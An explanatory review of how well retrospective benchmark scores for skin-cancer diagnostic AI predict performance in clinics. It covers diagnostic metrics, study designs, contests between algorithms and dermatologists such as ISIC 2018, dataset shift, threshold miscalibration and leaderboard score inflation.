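# How well retrospective benchmark results predict the performance of AI systems in use

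## What is being compared: test-set scores, clinical studies and routine use

Developers usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers. People who rely on the result need to know how well it predicts the system's performance on new cases and with real users. One algorithm for diagnosing skin cancer beat experts on stored images, but it fell 11.6 percentage points short of specialists when Menzies, Sinz and colleagues tested it on patients in Australia and Austria (*Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, 2023).

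*Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) reports the stored-image result, which came from an international contest. Twenty-seven experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.78 correct diagnoses per batch of 30 images, and the three best algorithms averaged 25.43. Both studies' results can be correct, because the researchers measured different things on different cases. Skin cancer is useful for studying the gap because researchers have studied some of the same algorithms on stored images and then in clinics and health services. The same question applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, whose developers publish benchmark scores with each release.

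### From image to decision

A skin-lesion classifier takes a photograph and returns a set of scores. It is usually a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from thousands of labelled images. *What is AI?* (Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues, 2020) describes the network as layers of filters, each of which detects a particular feature anywhere in the picture. Tschandl and colleagues ran a contest in which the network had to choose among seven categories, including melanoma (the deadliest form of skin cancer), basal cell carcinoma and the ordinary mole (melanocytic naevus).

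A rule then turns the scores into a decision. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reports two common rules among the systems it reviewed. One system returned whichever diagnosis had the highest probability. Others produced a single score between 0 and 1 and flagged the lesion if the score was 0.5 or above, a cut-off called the threshold.

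*Assessment of deep neural networks* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2020) tested an algorithm with a more elaborate rule. The algorithm added up its scores for five kinds of cancer, plus a fifth of its scores for ulcers and for actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of sun damage. The sum gave a malignancy score out of 100, and the algorithm flagged anything above 46.87 at one of its two preset thresholds. If a patient had several photographs, it kept the highest score, so an extra photograph could raise the result but not lower it.

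Designers choose a threshold according to which errors they most want to avoid. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) examines DERM, an algorithm that England's National Health Service uses on urgent referrals. It gives the example of a lesion with a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. The system may report this lesion as melanoma, because missing a melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary appointment. A clinician who assumes the label is the most likely diagnosis will misread it.

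Most of the images in this field come from dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier that shows structures below the surface. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* reports that dermoscopy raises clinicians' diagnostic sensitivity by 10–30%. Ideally, the correct diagnosis for each image comes from histopathology, in which a pathologist examines the removed tissue under a microscope. Of the 53 studies covered in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024), 22 used only lesions confirmed by histopathology, while 27 included diagnoses by expert consensus. If only suspicious lesions are removed and examined, cancers that looked harmless to everyone are never counted and sensitivity comes out too high, a distortion called verification bias.

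The six-step Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sun and is also a rough label for skin tone, from light (I) to dark (VI). Menzies and colleagues enrolled only patients with types I to III. Matin and Dinnes (2023) pointed out in *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* that the algorithms' performance on darker skin therefore remained unknown.

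### What the scores measure

The table below uses invented figures for 100 lesions, 20 of them malignant, which a classifier has scored from 0 to 1.

| Classifier's score | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | 12 | 8 |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.6 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.3 or below | 2 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.3, the classifier flags 42 lesions, 18 malignant and 24 benign. Its sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it flags, is 18/20, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of benign lesions it does not flag, is 56/80, or 70%. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, is 18/42, or 43%.

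When the threshold is raised to 0.6, the classifier flags only 20 lesions, 12 of them malignant. Sensitivity falls to 60%, while specificity rises to 90% and positive predictive value to 60%. Overall accuracy, the share of all 100 lesions classified correctly, rises from 74% to 84%, compared with 80% for a program that called every lesion benign. But the classifier now misses eight cancers instead of two.

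The area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against specificity as the threshold changes. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one malignant and one benign lesion. The malignant lesion is in a higher band in 1,200 of them (12 × 72 plus 6 × 56), and the two lesions share a band in another 304. The AUC is therefore (1,200 + 304/2)/1,600, or about 0.85.

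Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can hide a failure that matters in a clinic. Suppose a new camera halved every score. The order and the AUC would stay the same, but at the old threshold of 0.3 the classifier would find 12 cancers instead of 18. Calibration is the match between scores and real frequencies, so about one in five lesions with a score of 0.2 should turn out to be malignant. Matin and Dinnes complain that calibration gets little or no attention in studies that test algorithms in new populations.

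Comparing an algorithm with doctors is harder because a doctor gives a decision, with no threshold to adjust. Researchers commonly plot each doctor's sensitivity and specificity as a point and check whether it falls above or below the algorithm's curve. A dermatologist who flagged 18 of the 20 malignant lesions in the table and cleared 64 of the 80 benign ones would match the classifier's 90% sensitivity at the lower threshold, and their 80% specificity would be ten points higher than the classifier's. The arithmetic is fair, but this method lets researchers choose the algorithm's threshold after seeing the answers, whereas a system in use has to work with a threshold set beforehand.

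No single figure is enough to describe a system. Han and colleagues reported a positive predictive value of 45.4% for their algorithm, and Earnshaw and colleagues reported 46.5% for DERM among lesions with a histopathology result. But Han and colleagues' algorithm had a sensitivity of 62.7% and a specificity of 90.0%, while DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%. The predictive values are similar partly because cancer was much more common among the lesions in the English study of DERM.

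### Six ways to collect the cases

The retrospective test is the cheapest design. Researchers take cases that a hospital or archive already holds, keep some back during training and score the finished system on those, which Salinas and colleagues call an internal test set. Such a test can show whether what the system learned applies beyond its training images. It is a poor guide to how the system will perform with another hospital's patients and cameras, because any quirk of the original collection appears in both the training and the test images. Of the 53 comparisons between AI and clinicians in Salinas and colleagues' review, 50 were retrospective and 39 used only an internal test set.

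In a reader study, clinicians diagnose the same stored cases as the algorithm, which shows which does better from images. Tschandl and colleagues recruited 511 readers from 63 countries and drew the images at random from a pool of 1,511. The readers do not see the patient, and Du‐Harpur and colleagues object that dermatologists normally take a history and look at the rest of the skin before diagnosing. They note that experts in the study had a sensitivity of 81.2%, against 92% for dermatologists using dermoscopy in a review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. The two figures come from different lesions, so the gap is only suggestive.

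The mix of cases in a reader study can also be artificial. For its reader study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reused the same 1,511 images in batches of ten, each with two melanomas, one basal cell carcinoma and one early or precancerous growth. At least three in every ten images therefore showed a cancer. Of the biopsied lesions that Han and colleagues collected from eleven years at Severance Hospital in Seoul, 12% were malignant.

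External validation tests a system on cases from a source that supplied none of its training data, to see whether its skill carries over to another place. Han and colleagues, for example, took an algorithm trained on images from a different Seoul hospital and from websites, and ran it unmodified on 10,426 Severance cases. External validation can use either existing or newly collected cases, and all the Severance cases were on file before the researchers began. Only 14 of the 53 studies in the review by Salinas and colleagues used external data.

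In a prospective accuracy study, researchers enrol patients first and then record what the system and the clinicians conclude. This tests accuracy on the patients who attend, using the photographs that staff are able to take. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2025 and found 11 prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis that met their criteria. In two of the 11, researchers collected images prospectively but analysed the algorithm's results later, and the reviewers excluded those results. Nine of the 11 enrolled only patients with pigmented, melanocytic or suspicious lesions, which excludes many of the harmless growths that clinicians see every day.

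A prospective study can also run without affecting patients' care. In *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) call this "shadow mode" and contrast it with live evaluation, in which the decisions affect patients directly. They also note that the field had no agreed names for the stages of evaluation. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* uses "silent prospective evaluation" for a similar step. Accuracy in shadow mode does not show what doctors will do once they can see the system's output.

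Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that a tool meant to support people should be tested by comparing decision-makers who use it with decision-makers who don't. Users may ignore a correct output or rely on a wrong one, so the software's accuracy alone does not determine how accurate their decisions will be. Small live studies come first and look for safety and usability problems. Vasey and colleagues treat a comparison group as optional at this stage because the studies are usually too small to show whether the tool works. Larger trials randomise patients or whole clinics, or introduce the system at one site after another, and can measure health outcomes as well as diagnoses. Of the 11 prospective melanoma studies, only one reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with AI.

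Monitoring after deployment tracks whether performance in routine use drifts as patients, equipment and software change, and what the service gains or loses. Its cases are the most relevant, but records of the correct answers are often the least complete. Earnshaw and colleagues followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed for one hospital department in north-west England. They could count the appointments it saved, which cannot be measured from stored images. But they had to calculate sensitivity and specificity from the 353 lesions with a usable AI diagnosis and a histopathology result, because most of the lesions were never biopsied.

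### Absolute performance, margin over clinicians and ranking of systems

A benchmark result might predict three things about later use: absolute performance (the score itself), the margin over clinicians (the difference between the system's score and theirs on the same cases), and the ranking of competing systems. The invented percentages of correct diagnoses below show how a benchmark can predict one of these correctly and another wrongly.

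| | Stored images | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 68 | 80 | 77 |
| System B | 76 | 64 | 76 | 79 |
| Specialists | 70 | 58 | 85 | 70 |

Cases in Clinic 1 are harder than those in the benchmark. System A's score falls by 12 points there, but the specialists' score falls by the same amount, so System A keeps its ten-point lead over them. It also still leads System B. In Clinic 2, System A scores the same as on the benchmark, but the specialists can now question and examine the patient. They reach 85%, which puts System A five points behind them instead of ten points ahead. In Clinic 3, both systems score within three points of their benchmark results and still beat the specialists, but System B now scores higher than System A. A hospital that bought System A because it topped the benchmark would therefore have the weaker product.

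The data of Han and colleagues resemble Clinic 2. When 44 dermatologists saw only photographs, they performed about as well as the algorithm. Sensitivity was 65.8% for the dermatologists and 66.9% for the algorithm, and specificity was 85.7% and 87.4%. The researchers also compared the algorithm with the diagnoses that 65 attending physicians had recorded after examining the patients. In this comparison, the algorithm's sensitivity was 62.7% and its specificity 90.0%, only slightly different from before, while the physicians reached 70.2% and 95.6%. Most of the change in the gap between doctors and algorithm came from the doctors' results. Access to the patient may not explain the whole change, because these were different doctors and the photograph test used a subset of the cases.

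An algorithm can score higher on one image set than on another and still compare less well with clinicians. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* reports one algorithm's accuracy on four image sets, counting only its first-choice diagnosis. On one set its accuracy was 39.2%, close to the 36.8% of six general physicians. On another it was 46.5%, well below the 60.1% that dermatologists had achieved in an earlier study. Part of the change in margin arises because the first comparison was with general physicians and the second with dermatologists.

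Even on the same test set, the ranking of systems can be uncertain and can depend on the metric. For the top three entrants in the 2018 contest, Salinas and colleagues list sensitivities of 88.5% for the company MetaOptima, 85.6% for DAISYLab and 84.5% for a group at Sun Yat-sen University. Each figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is wider than the gap between first and third. By AUC, DAISYLab ranked first, at 0.971, and MetaOptima second, at 0.963.

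## Retrospective contests between algorithms and dermatologists

The claim that AI diagnoses skin cancer as well as dermatologists, or better, comes mainly from reader studies published between 2017 and 2019. The earliest such study that Salinas and colleagues list dates from 2002. In it, a program and a trained dermatologist each found 92% of the melanomas in a set of 341 lesions, but the dermatologist correctly cleared 99% of the other lesions and the program only 74%. The programs that outperformed dermatologists fifteen years later were convolutional networks trained on far more images.

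### The first wins, 2017 to 2019

Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, took a Google network that had learned to recognise everyday objects and retrained it on about 127,000 images of skin disease. They then tested it on three sets of biopsied lesions:

- 135 photographs, of 65 common skin cancers (keratinocyte carcinomas) and 70 harmless warty growths (seborrhoeic keratoses)
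- 130 photographs, of 33 melanomas and 97 moles
- 111 dermoscopic images, of 71 melanomas and 40 moles

In each test, 21 to 25 dermatologists saw only the image and said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three sets, and most of the dermatologists' results fell below its ROC curve. When the researchers asked instead whether each lesion was malignant or benign, the network outperformed the average dermatologist by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average member of the panel and a good one.

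These tasks were narrow in that the network did not have to tell a mole from a warty growth, because the researchers counted only its scores for the lesion's known group. On the broader task of sorting images into nine disease groups, the network was right 55.4% of the time, and two dermatologists were right 53.3% and 55.0% of the time. Esteva and colleagues treat that comparison as inconclusive because dermatologists had labeled many of the images without a biopsy.

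The mix of lesions was also unusual. Melanomas made up 64% of the dermoscopic test but only 9% of the 1,010 images from which the researchers drew it. Esteva and colleagues describe the draw as random, yet a simple random draw of 140 images, the number they started with, would have produced about 12 melanomas. The network's AUC was nearly the same on the full collection, so the mix probably does not explain the result. Outsiders had trouble checking the result, however. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* objects that the data were never released and that nobody had run the network on a public benchmark. Esteva and colleagues say the test images are available from two archives, but the medical images used in training are restricted.

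A year later, *Man against machine* (2018), by Holger Haenssle and colleagues, reported a contest between a neural network and 58 dermatologists, 30 of them experts. The dermatologists judged 100 lesions twice. From the dermoscopic image alone, they averaged a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. With clinical information and further images, they reached 88.9% and 75.7%. The network saw only the dermoscopic image, and its specificity was 82.5% at the dermatologists' sensitivity. The extra information cut the network's lead in specificity from about 11 points to about 7. The news site Medical Xpress (2018) ran the story under a headline that included "AI is better than dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer".

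Titus Brinker's group in Heidelberg ran two larger contests, both published in 2019. In one, 157 German dermatologists judged 100 dermoscopic images. Du‐Harpur and colleagues report that the dermatologists averaged a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60%, while the network had a specificity of 86.5% at the same sensitivity. Only 20 of the lesions were melanomas, so missing one lowered sensitivity by five percentage points. Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural networks are superior to dermatologists in melanoma image classification*, judged the 100-image set too small to show that a network systematically outperforms dermatologists.

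The researchers' other contest used 804 biopsied lesions, half melanomas and half moles. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals completed 144 questionnaires of 134 images each, and junior doctors filled in 92 of these. The researchers took the majority answer for each image. The dermatologists' sensitivity was 67.2% and their specificity 62.2%, against 82.3% and 77.9% for the network. Board-certified dermatologists found even fewer of the melanomas (63.2%), although they correctly identified more of the moles, so junior doctors were not the reason for the low human score.

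"Dermatologist level" was therefore a different standard in each contest. When given clinical information, the dermatologists in Haenssle's 2018 study did about as well on that study's images as Brinker's winning network did on the images in its own contest. The networks' wins are evidence of how much they outperformed particular readers on particular images, but they do not establish how well the networks or the dermatologists would perform in another setting.

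### The 2018 ISIC challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, has held open contests for diagnostic software since 2016. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (2019) describes two changes that the organisers made for the 2018 round. They scored diagnoses by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across the seven categories, so a program that called every lesion a mole would score one in seven however many moles the test contained. They also added test images from institutions that had supplied none of the training images, which provided some external validation.

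Laboratories received 10,015 labelled images for training, and 77 laboratories entered 139 algorithms. Tschandl and colleagues then showed human readers the 1,511 test images online, in random batches of 30, during August and September 2018. Of the 511 readers, 283 were board-certified dermatologists, 118 were dermatologists in training and 83 were general practitioners. Readers and algorithms chose from the same seven categories: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, very early squamous cancers and their precursors, moles, harmless keratoses, dermatofibromas (small firm nodules) and blood-vessel lesions. Fryman (2019) notes in *Physicians Versus Machine-Learning Algorithms in Classifying Pigmented Skin Lesions* that most earlier tests were narrower, with only melanoma and mole as choices.

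All the algorithms together averaged 19.92 correct answers per batch, and all the readers averaged 17.91. The better-known result compares the three best algorithms, which averaged 25.43, with the 27 experts, who averaged 18.78. This comparison slightly favors the algorithms, because they were chosen by their scores in the contest and the experts by their years of practice. The average algorithm was only about one answer ahead of the average expert. But a hospital would want one of the best algorithms, and with 1,511 test images, luck could explain only a small part of their 6.65-answer lead.

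The researchers also split the images by source. The experts trailed the top three algorithms by 11.4% on images from sources that had contributed to the training set. On images from other sources, the gap was about two-thirds smaller, at 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 6.3%). These percentages can be compared with each other, but they must be on a different scale from the batch scores, since 6.65 answers out of 30 is 22%.

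This was an early warning because the algorithms, the experts, the seven categories and the online format were all unchanged, and no patient or clinic was yet involved. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the algorithms were significantly less accurate on lesions from centres that had supplied no training images, so the gap did not narrow merely because the experts did better. Almost any hospital that buys such a system will also have supplied no training images, so the 3.6% figure is the better guide to what it should expect. That figure had little weight in the overall result because, according to Salinas and colleagues, only 316 of the 1,511 images came from the outside centres, which were in Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina.

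The split has its own weaknesses, because there were only 316 outside images, and they may have contained a different mix of diagnoses or lesions that experts found easier. But Brinker and colleagues had a similar worry about their own network, whose test images came from the same archive as its training images. They suspected that a network could learn features of the collection, such as the type of dermatoscope or the lighting. In a preliminary study, a network trained on ISIC images did well on other ISIC images but worse on a separate collection, PH2. Retraining the last layers on just 100 of the new images completely restored its performance. That is encouraging for a hospital that can collect and label such images, though Brinker and colleagues left open whether this would work for every new source.

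Some systems performed more consistently. *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020) tested Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial neural network approved for sale in the European Union, on 100 new cases and two public collections. Its AUC was 0.918 on the new cases, 0.939 on MSK-1 and 0.926 on the ISIC 2018 test images, with no significant difference between them. Its sensitivity was less stable. At the manufacturer's standard threshold, it missed about 6% of the malignant lesions in MSK-1 and 15% in the ISIC images (sensitivities of 94.2% and 84.7%).

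### Pooled results and newer models

Salinas and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and combined the results of 19, all of which used dermoscopic images and a two-way choice such as benign or malignant. The algorithms' lead depended heavily on whom they were compared with.

| Comparison | Algorithms: sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 87.0% / 77.1% | 79.8% / 73.6% |
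| Expert dermatologists | 86.3% / 78.4% | 84.2% / 74.4% |
| Generalists | 92.5% / 66.5% | 64.6% / 72.8% |

The algorithms' own figures change from row to row because each comparison draws on different studies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. In the comparison with experts, the algorithms would find 86 cancers with 194 false alarms, and the experts would find 84 with 230. Salinas and colleagues call this clinically comparable. In the comparison with generalists, the algorithms would find about 93 cancers with about 300 false alarms, and the generalists would find 65 with 245. The algorithms flag lesions more readily, which explains a little of their advantage, but giving up six points of specificity would not normally raise sensitivity by 28 points. On stored images, the case for AI is therefore much stronger where the alternative is a generalist rather than an expert.

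Since that review, developers have moved from networks built for one task to foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and can then be adapted to many tasks. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* presents PanDerm, which Siyuan Yan and colleagues trained on 2.1 million images from 11 institutions. The images include ordinary close-ups, dermoscopy, whole-body photographs and microscope slides. Most of the training needed no diagnoses, because the network learned by predicting hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

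Yan and colleagues tested PanDerm on 28 benchmarks, with tasks ranging from diagnosis and mole counting to predicting whether a melanoma would spread. It outperformed the other AI models on all of them, often after training on only a tenth of the labelled examples. It also led on melanoma images from seven outside medical centres, which is better evidence of a lasting advantage than a win on familiar data. But a model can rank first with a modest score. When PanDerm had to detect changes between dermoscopic images of the same lesion taken some months apart, its AUC was 0.706 on the larger of two collections. That was the best result of any model tested, but PanDerm would still score an unchanged lesion above a changed one about three times in ten.

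Three reader studies tested PanDerm, but only one was a contest with clinicians. In that study, PanDerm beat them by 10.2% at detecting early melanomas from series of images taken over time. The other two measured how much PanDerm helped people. Clinicians' accuracy on dermoscopic images rose by 11%, and health workers who were not dermatologists improved by 16.5% at choosing among 128 skin conditions. The dermoscopy study reused the test images from the 2018 contest, although PanDerm is a much newer model. Researchers have since compared PanDerm with 652 physicians on images from new sources.

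### What the format adds and removes

One strength of these contests is that everyone judges the same lesions, and a biopsy has usually confirmed the diagnosis. They also let researchers show hundreds of melanomas to hundreds of doctors within weeks, which no single clinic could do. During the 2018 contest, the ISIC organisers withheld the diagnoses for the test images, which made it hard for entrants to train on the answers.

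Du‐Harpur and colleagues object that the doctors in these contests do not see the patient. Tschandl told The ASCO Post, in *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, that the computer analyses only an "optical snapshot", whereas physicians also consider age, risk and how long the lesion has been there. Brinker and colleagues add that a doctor can feel how soft or hard a lesion is. Withholding this information from doctors favours the algorithm.

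In a 2020 study that measured part of this effect, Haenssle and colleagues showed 96 dermatologists the same 100 lesions, first as a dermoscopic image and then with a close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location. At each stage, the dermatologists classified each lesion as benign or malignant and decided what to do about it.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
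| Algorithm, dermoscopic image only | 95.0% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| Dermatologists, dermoscopic image only: diagnosis | 83.8% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| Dermatologists, dermoscopic image only: decision | 89.0% | 80.7% | 84.0% |
| Dermatologists, with added information: diagnosis | 90.6% | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Dermatologists, with added information: decision | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.9% |
| Experts, with added information: decision | 94.8% | 84.4% | 88.5% |

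The algorithm's answers are the same in every comparison, but its accuracy ranges from almost four points above the dermatologists' to about two points below theirs, and more than four below the experts'. If the researchers had published only the single-image diagnoses, the study would have looked like another case of AI outperforming dermatologists. Some of the improvement in the decision rows comes from lenient scoring, because a follow-up appointment counted as a correct answer for a benign lesion. But the dermatologists' diagnoses alone also improved by more than five points once they had the added information.

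Algorithms have sometimes beaten dermatologists even when the dermatologists had more information. The network in Haenssle's 2018 study stayed ahead after the dermatologists received more material. Salinas and colleagues list another example, from Severance Hospital in Seoul. Clinical information raised 60 doctors' specificity on moles and melanomas of the palms and soles from 69.5% to 76.4%, but the algorithm's was 96%. Algorithms can also use more than a single image. Haenssle and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pair of networks, one for close-ups and one for dermoscopy, did better together than either alone. Their 2020 comparison gave the added information only to the doctors, and an algorithm built to use it might have regained the lead.

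A fixed list of diagnoses mostly favours the algorithm too. Ruling out everything else helps both sides, but doctors are trained for an open-ended question, while the algorithm is trained on exactly the categories on the list. Short lists can also leave out the lesions an algorithm classifies poorly. In the 2020 study, Moleanalyzer Pro correctly classified all the melanomas and 90% of the moles, the two categories in Brinker's contests. But it flagged half of the solar lentigines, which are harmless sun spots, and missed 40% of the squamous cell carcinomas. A contest limited to melanomas and moles would have included none of these errors, though the percentages are rough because there were only a few lesions of each kind.

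The extra cancers in the test sets affect how useful the winner looks more than they affect who wins, since neither sensitivity nor specificity depends directly on how common cancer is. In Brinker's set, where half the lesions were melanomas, the network's positive predictive value was about 79%. If one lesion in twenty were a melanoma and the network's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would be about 16%. Enrichment could still favor the network slightly. Brinker and colleagues trained it on the same half-and-half mix used in the test, whereas the dermatologists had formed their habits in clinics where melanoma is much rarer. The researchers told the dermatologists the proportion in advance to reduce this problem.

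Relying on biopsied lesions probably makes more difference. A benign mole usually gets into such a collection because a doctor thought it might be cancer. The human readers therefore see many of the moles most likely to mislead a dermatologist, without the easy ones that would raise their specificity in a clinic. Brinker and colleagues give this as the reason their dermatologists scored below the usual level, and Du‐Harpur and colleagues suspect that it lowers dermatologists' scores across the field. Those moles may also be hard for an algorithm to classify, but they were selected because doctors found them suspicious, not because an algorithm had flagged them. Verification bias, by contrast, favors the readers, because they aren't tested on melanomas that no doctor thought worth removing.

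## Why a score can change between test set and clinic: theory and controlled tests

In the 2018 ISIC challenge, the best algorithms' lead over the experts shrank by about two-thirds on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. The contest results cannot show why. A score can change because the patients or the camera are different, because the reference diagnoses were made in another way, or because the first score was partly luck. The cause matters because a hospital can correct a badly placed threshold by moving it, but that does little for an algorithm that never learned to recognise the disease.

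### How common the disease is and how hard the cases are

The easiest change to calculate is in positive predictive value, which depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of all lesions that are malignant):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator represents the malignant lesions the system flags, and the denominator adds the benign ones it flags by mistake. The table applies the formula to 10,000 lesions, with sensitivity fixed at 95% and specificity at 80%.

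| Malignant lesions | Cancers flagged | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,750 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 600 (6%) | 570 | 1,880 | 23% |
| 30 (0.3%) | 28 or 29 | 1,994 | 1.4% |

The first row has the same mix of malignant and benign lesions as Brinker's larger contest. The last row is closer to what a phone app might receive if people photographed every mole they had. At that prevalence about 70 of every 71 alarms are false, even though the algorithm is as good as in the first row. A negative result is more reassuring in the last row, where about one cleared lesion in 5,300 is malignant, compared with one in 17 in the first, but only one lesion in 333 was malignant there before testing.

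The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but moving to a different clinic usually changes them too. Suppose an algorithm correctly clears 95% of harmless moles that look plain and 60% of those that look odd. In an archive of biopsied moles where 80% of the harmless ones look odd, its specificity is 67%. In a clinic where only 20% of them look odd, it is 88%. Sensitivity can fall if the clinic's melanomas are earlier and fainter than the archive's. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. Because of it, two studies of the same algorithm can report quite different figures even if both were done honestly.

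The way researchers count cases can have a similar effect. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues criticise one prospective study for counting patients instead of lesions. A patient with several lesions counted as correctly diagnosed if any melanoma was found among them, even if other lesions were misclassified, which made accuracy look higher.

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of biopsied lesions from Stanford's clinics and ran three existing algorithms on them. The algorithms' AUCs fell from between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test data to between 0.56 and 0.67 on the new set. The new set is harder because every lesion had been biopsied and, as the researchers acknowledge, an unusual number are therefore ambiguous. It also differs from the original test sets in skin tone,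 diagnoses and type of photograph, so the size of the fall cannot be attributed to difficulty alone.

### When the threshold stays put and the scores move

Suppose an algorithm's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for benign lesions and 2 for malignant ones. The AUC is then 0.92. To catch 95% of the cancers, the developer sets the threshold at 0.355, 1.645 standard deviations below the malignant mean, which gives a specificity of 64%.

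Suppose a clinic now buys a camera that lowers every score by 0.5. The AUC is still 0.92 because the two distributions are as far apart as before. But the malignant mean is now 1.5, and only about 87% of the cancers score above the 0.355 threshold. Specificity rises from 64% to 80%. In a group of 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant, the algorithm would miss about 13 cancers instead of five, while its overall accuracy would rise from 67% to 81%. A manager who tracked only accuracy and AUC would not see that it was missing more cancers.

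Lowering the threshold by 0.5 would restore the original performance, but the clinic must first collect cancers with confirmed diagnoses to know that the threshold needs lowering. If the algorithm found 19 of 20 local melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 76% to 99%, which is too wide to distinguish its sensitivity with the old camera from its sensitivity with the new one.

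Daneshjou and colleagues fixed each algorithm's threshold on its original data, then tested the algorithms on photographs from Stanford. The threshold failed for one algorithm, which had been trained only on dermoscopic images from a public collection called HAM10000. Its sensitivity was 68% on its own test set, but it classified most lesions in the Stanford images, which were ordinary photographs taken from about six inches away, as benign. A different threshold would have found more of the cancers but also raised many false alarms, because the algorithm's AUC had fallen from 0.92 to 0.67.

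### Diseases the algorithm never saw and labels made by eye

An algorithm with a fixed list of diagnoses must assign every lesion one of them. If a rare tumour is not on the list, the algorithm will label it as the listed diagnosis it most resembles, sometimes with a high score. Test sets made from the same archive as the training data seldom reveal this error, because a disease absent from one is usually absent from the other.

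When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diagnoses from the Stanford set, the three algorithms' AUCs rose from 0.65 to 0.74, from 0.56 to 0.64 and from 0.67 to 0.71. All were still well below the original results, so unfamiliar diseases explain only part of the loss. Unfamiliarity may account for less than the full improvement, because the uncommon lesions were also harder for people. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs, and the AUC of their majority vote rose from 0.72 to 0.82 without the uncommon diagnoses.

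The dermatologists' answers also show how a benchmark can mislead when its labels aren't confirmed by biopsy. Their majority vote identified 71% of the malignant lesions in the full set. If a benchmark used those votes as its answer key, an algorithm that reproduced them perfectly would score 100% while finding only 71% of the cancers. A better algorithm that also flagged the other 29% would lose marks for each one. The dermatologists' labels were also less accurate on dark skin, so such a benchmark would hide more errors in patients with dark skin.

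Labels made by eye affect training as well as testing. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an experiment by Hekler and colleagues in which a melanoma classifier trained on dermatologists' opinions did significantly worse than one trained on pathologists' diagnoses. Studies also differ in how they establish the correct answer. In the 11 prospective melanoma studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, histopathology confirmed the melanomas, but the evidence that a lesion was benign varied between biopsy, follow-up and expert agreement, so specificity did not mean quite the same thing in every study.

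### Why the winner's score is too high

The best score in a contest tends to overstate how good the winner is, even when nobody has seen the test images before. In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) explain why using programs that guess fair coin tosses. A single program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 tosses right, but if 1,000 programs guess independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. A leaderboard would list that program's accuracy as at least 90%, although its expected accuracy on new tosses would be 50%.

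The same reasoning gives a rough upper estimate of how much the top score was inflated in the 2018 ISIC challenge, which had 139 algorithms and 1,511 test images. For an algorithm with a true accuracy of 80%, the measured score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,511), or about one percentage point. If all 139 algorithms had been equally good and had made their errors independently, the top score would have been about 2.6 points too high on average.

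Neither condition held. The entrants differed widely in skill, so the leaders needed little luck to finish ahead of the rest. All the entrants also answered the same questions, so an easy set of images would raise everyone's score together, and only luck that entrants don't share can produce a false winner. If the luck in any two scores had a correlation of 0.75, the 2.6 points would shrink to 2.6 × √(1 − 0.75) = 1.3. (The contest's own metric, balanced accuracy, is noisier than this because a disease with few images counts as much as one with many.) *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers are highly similar in this way, and that the similarity lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before its scores become misleading.

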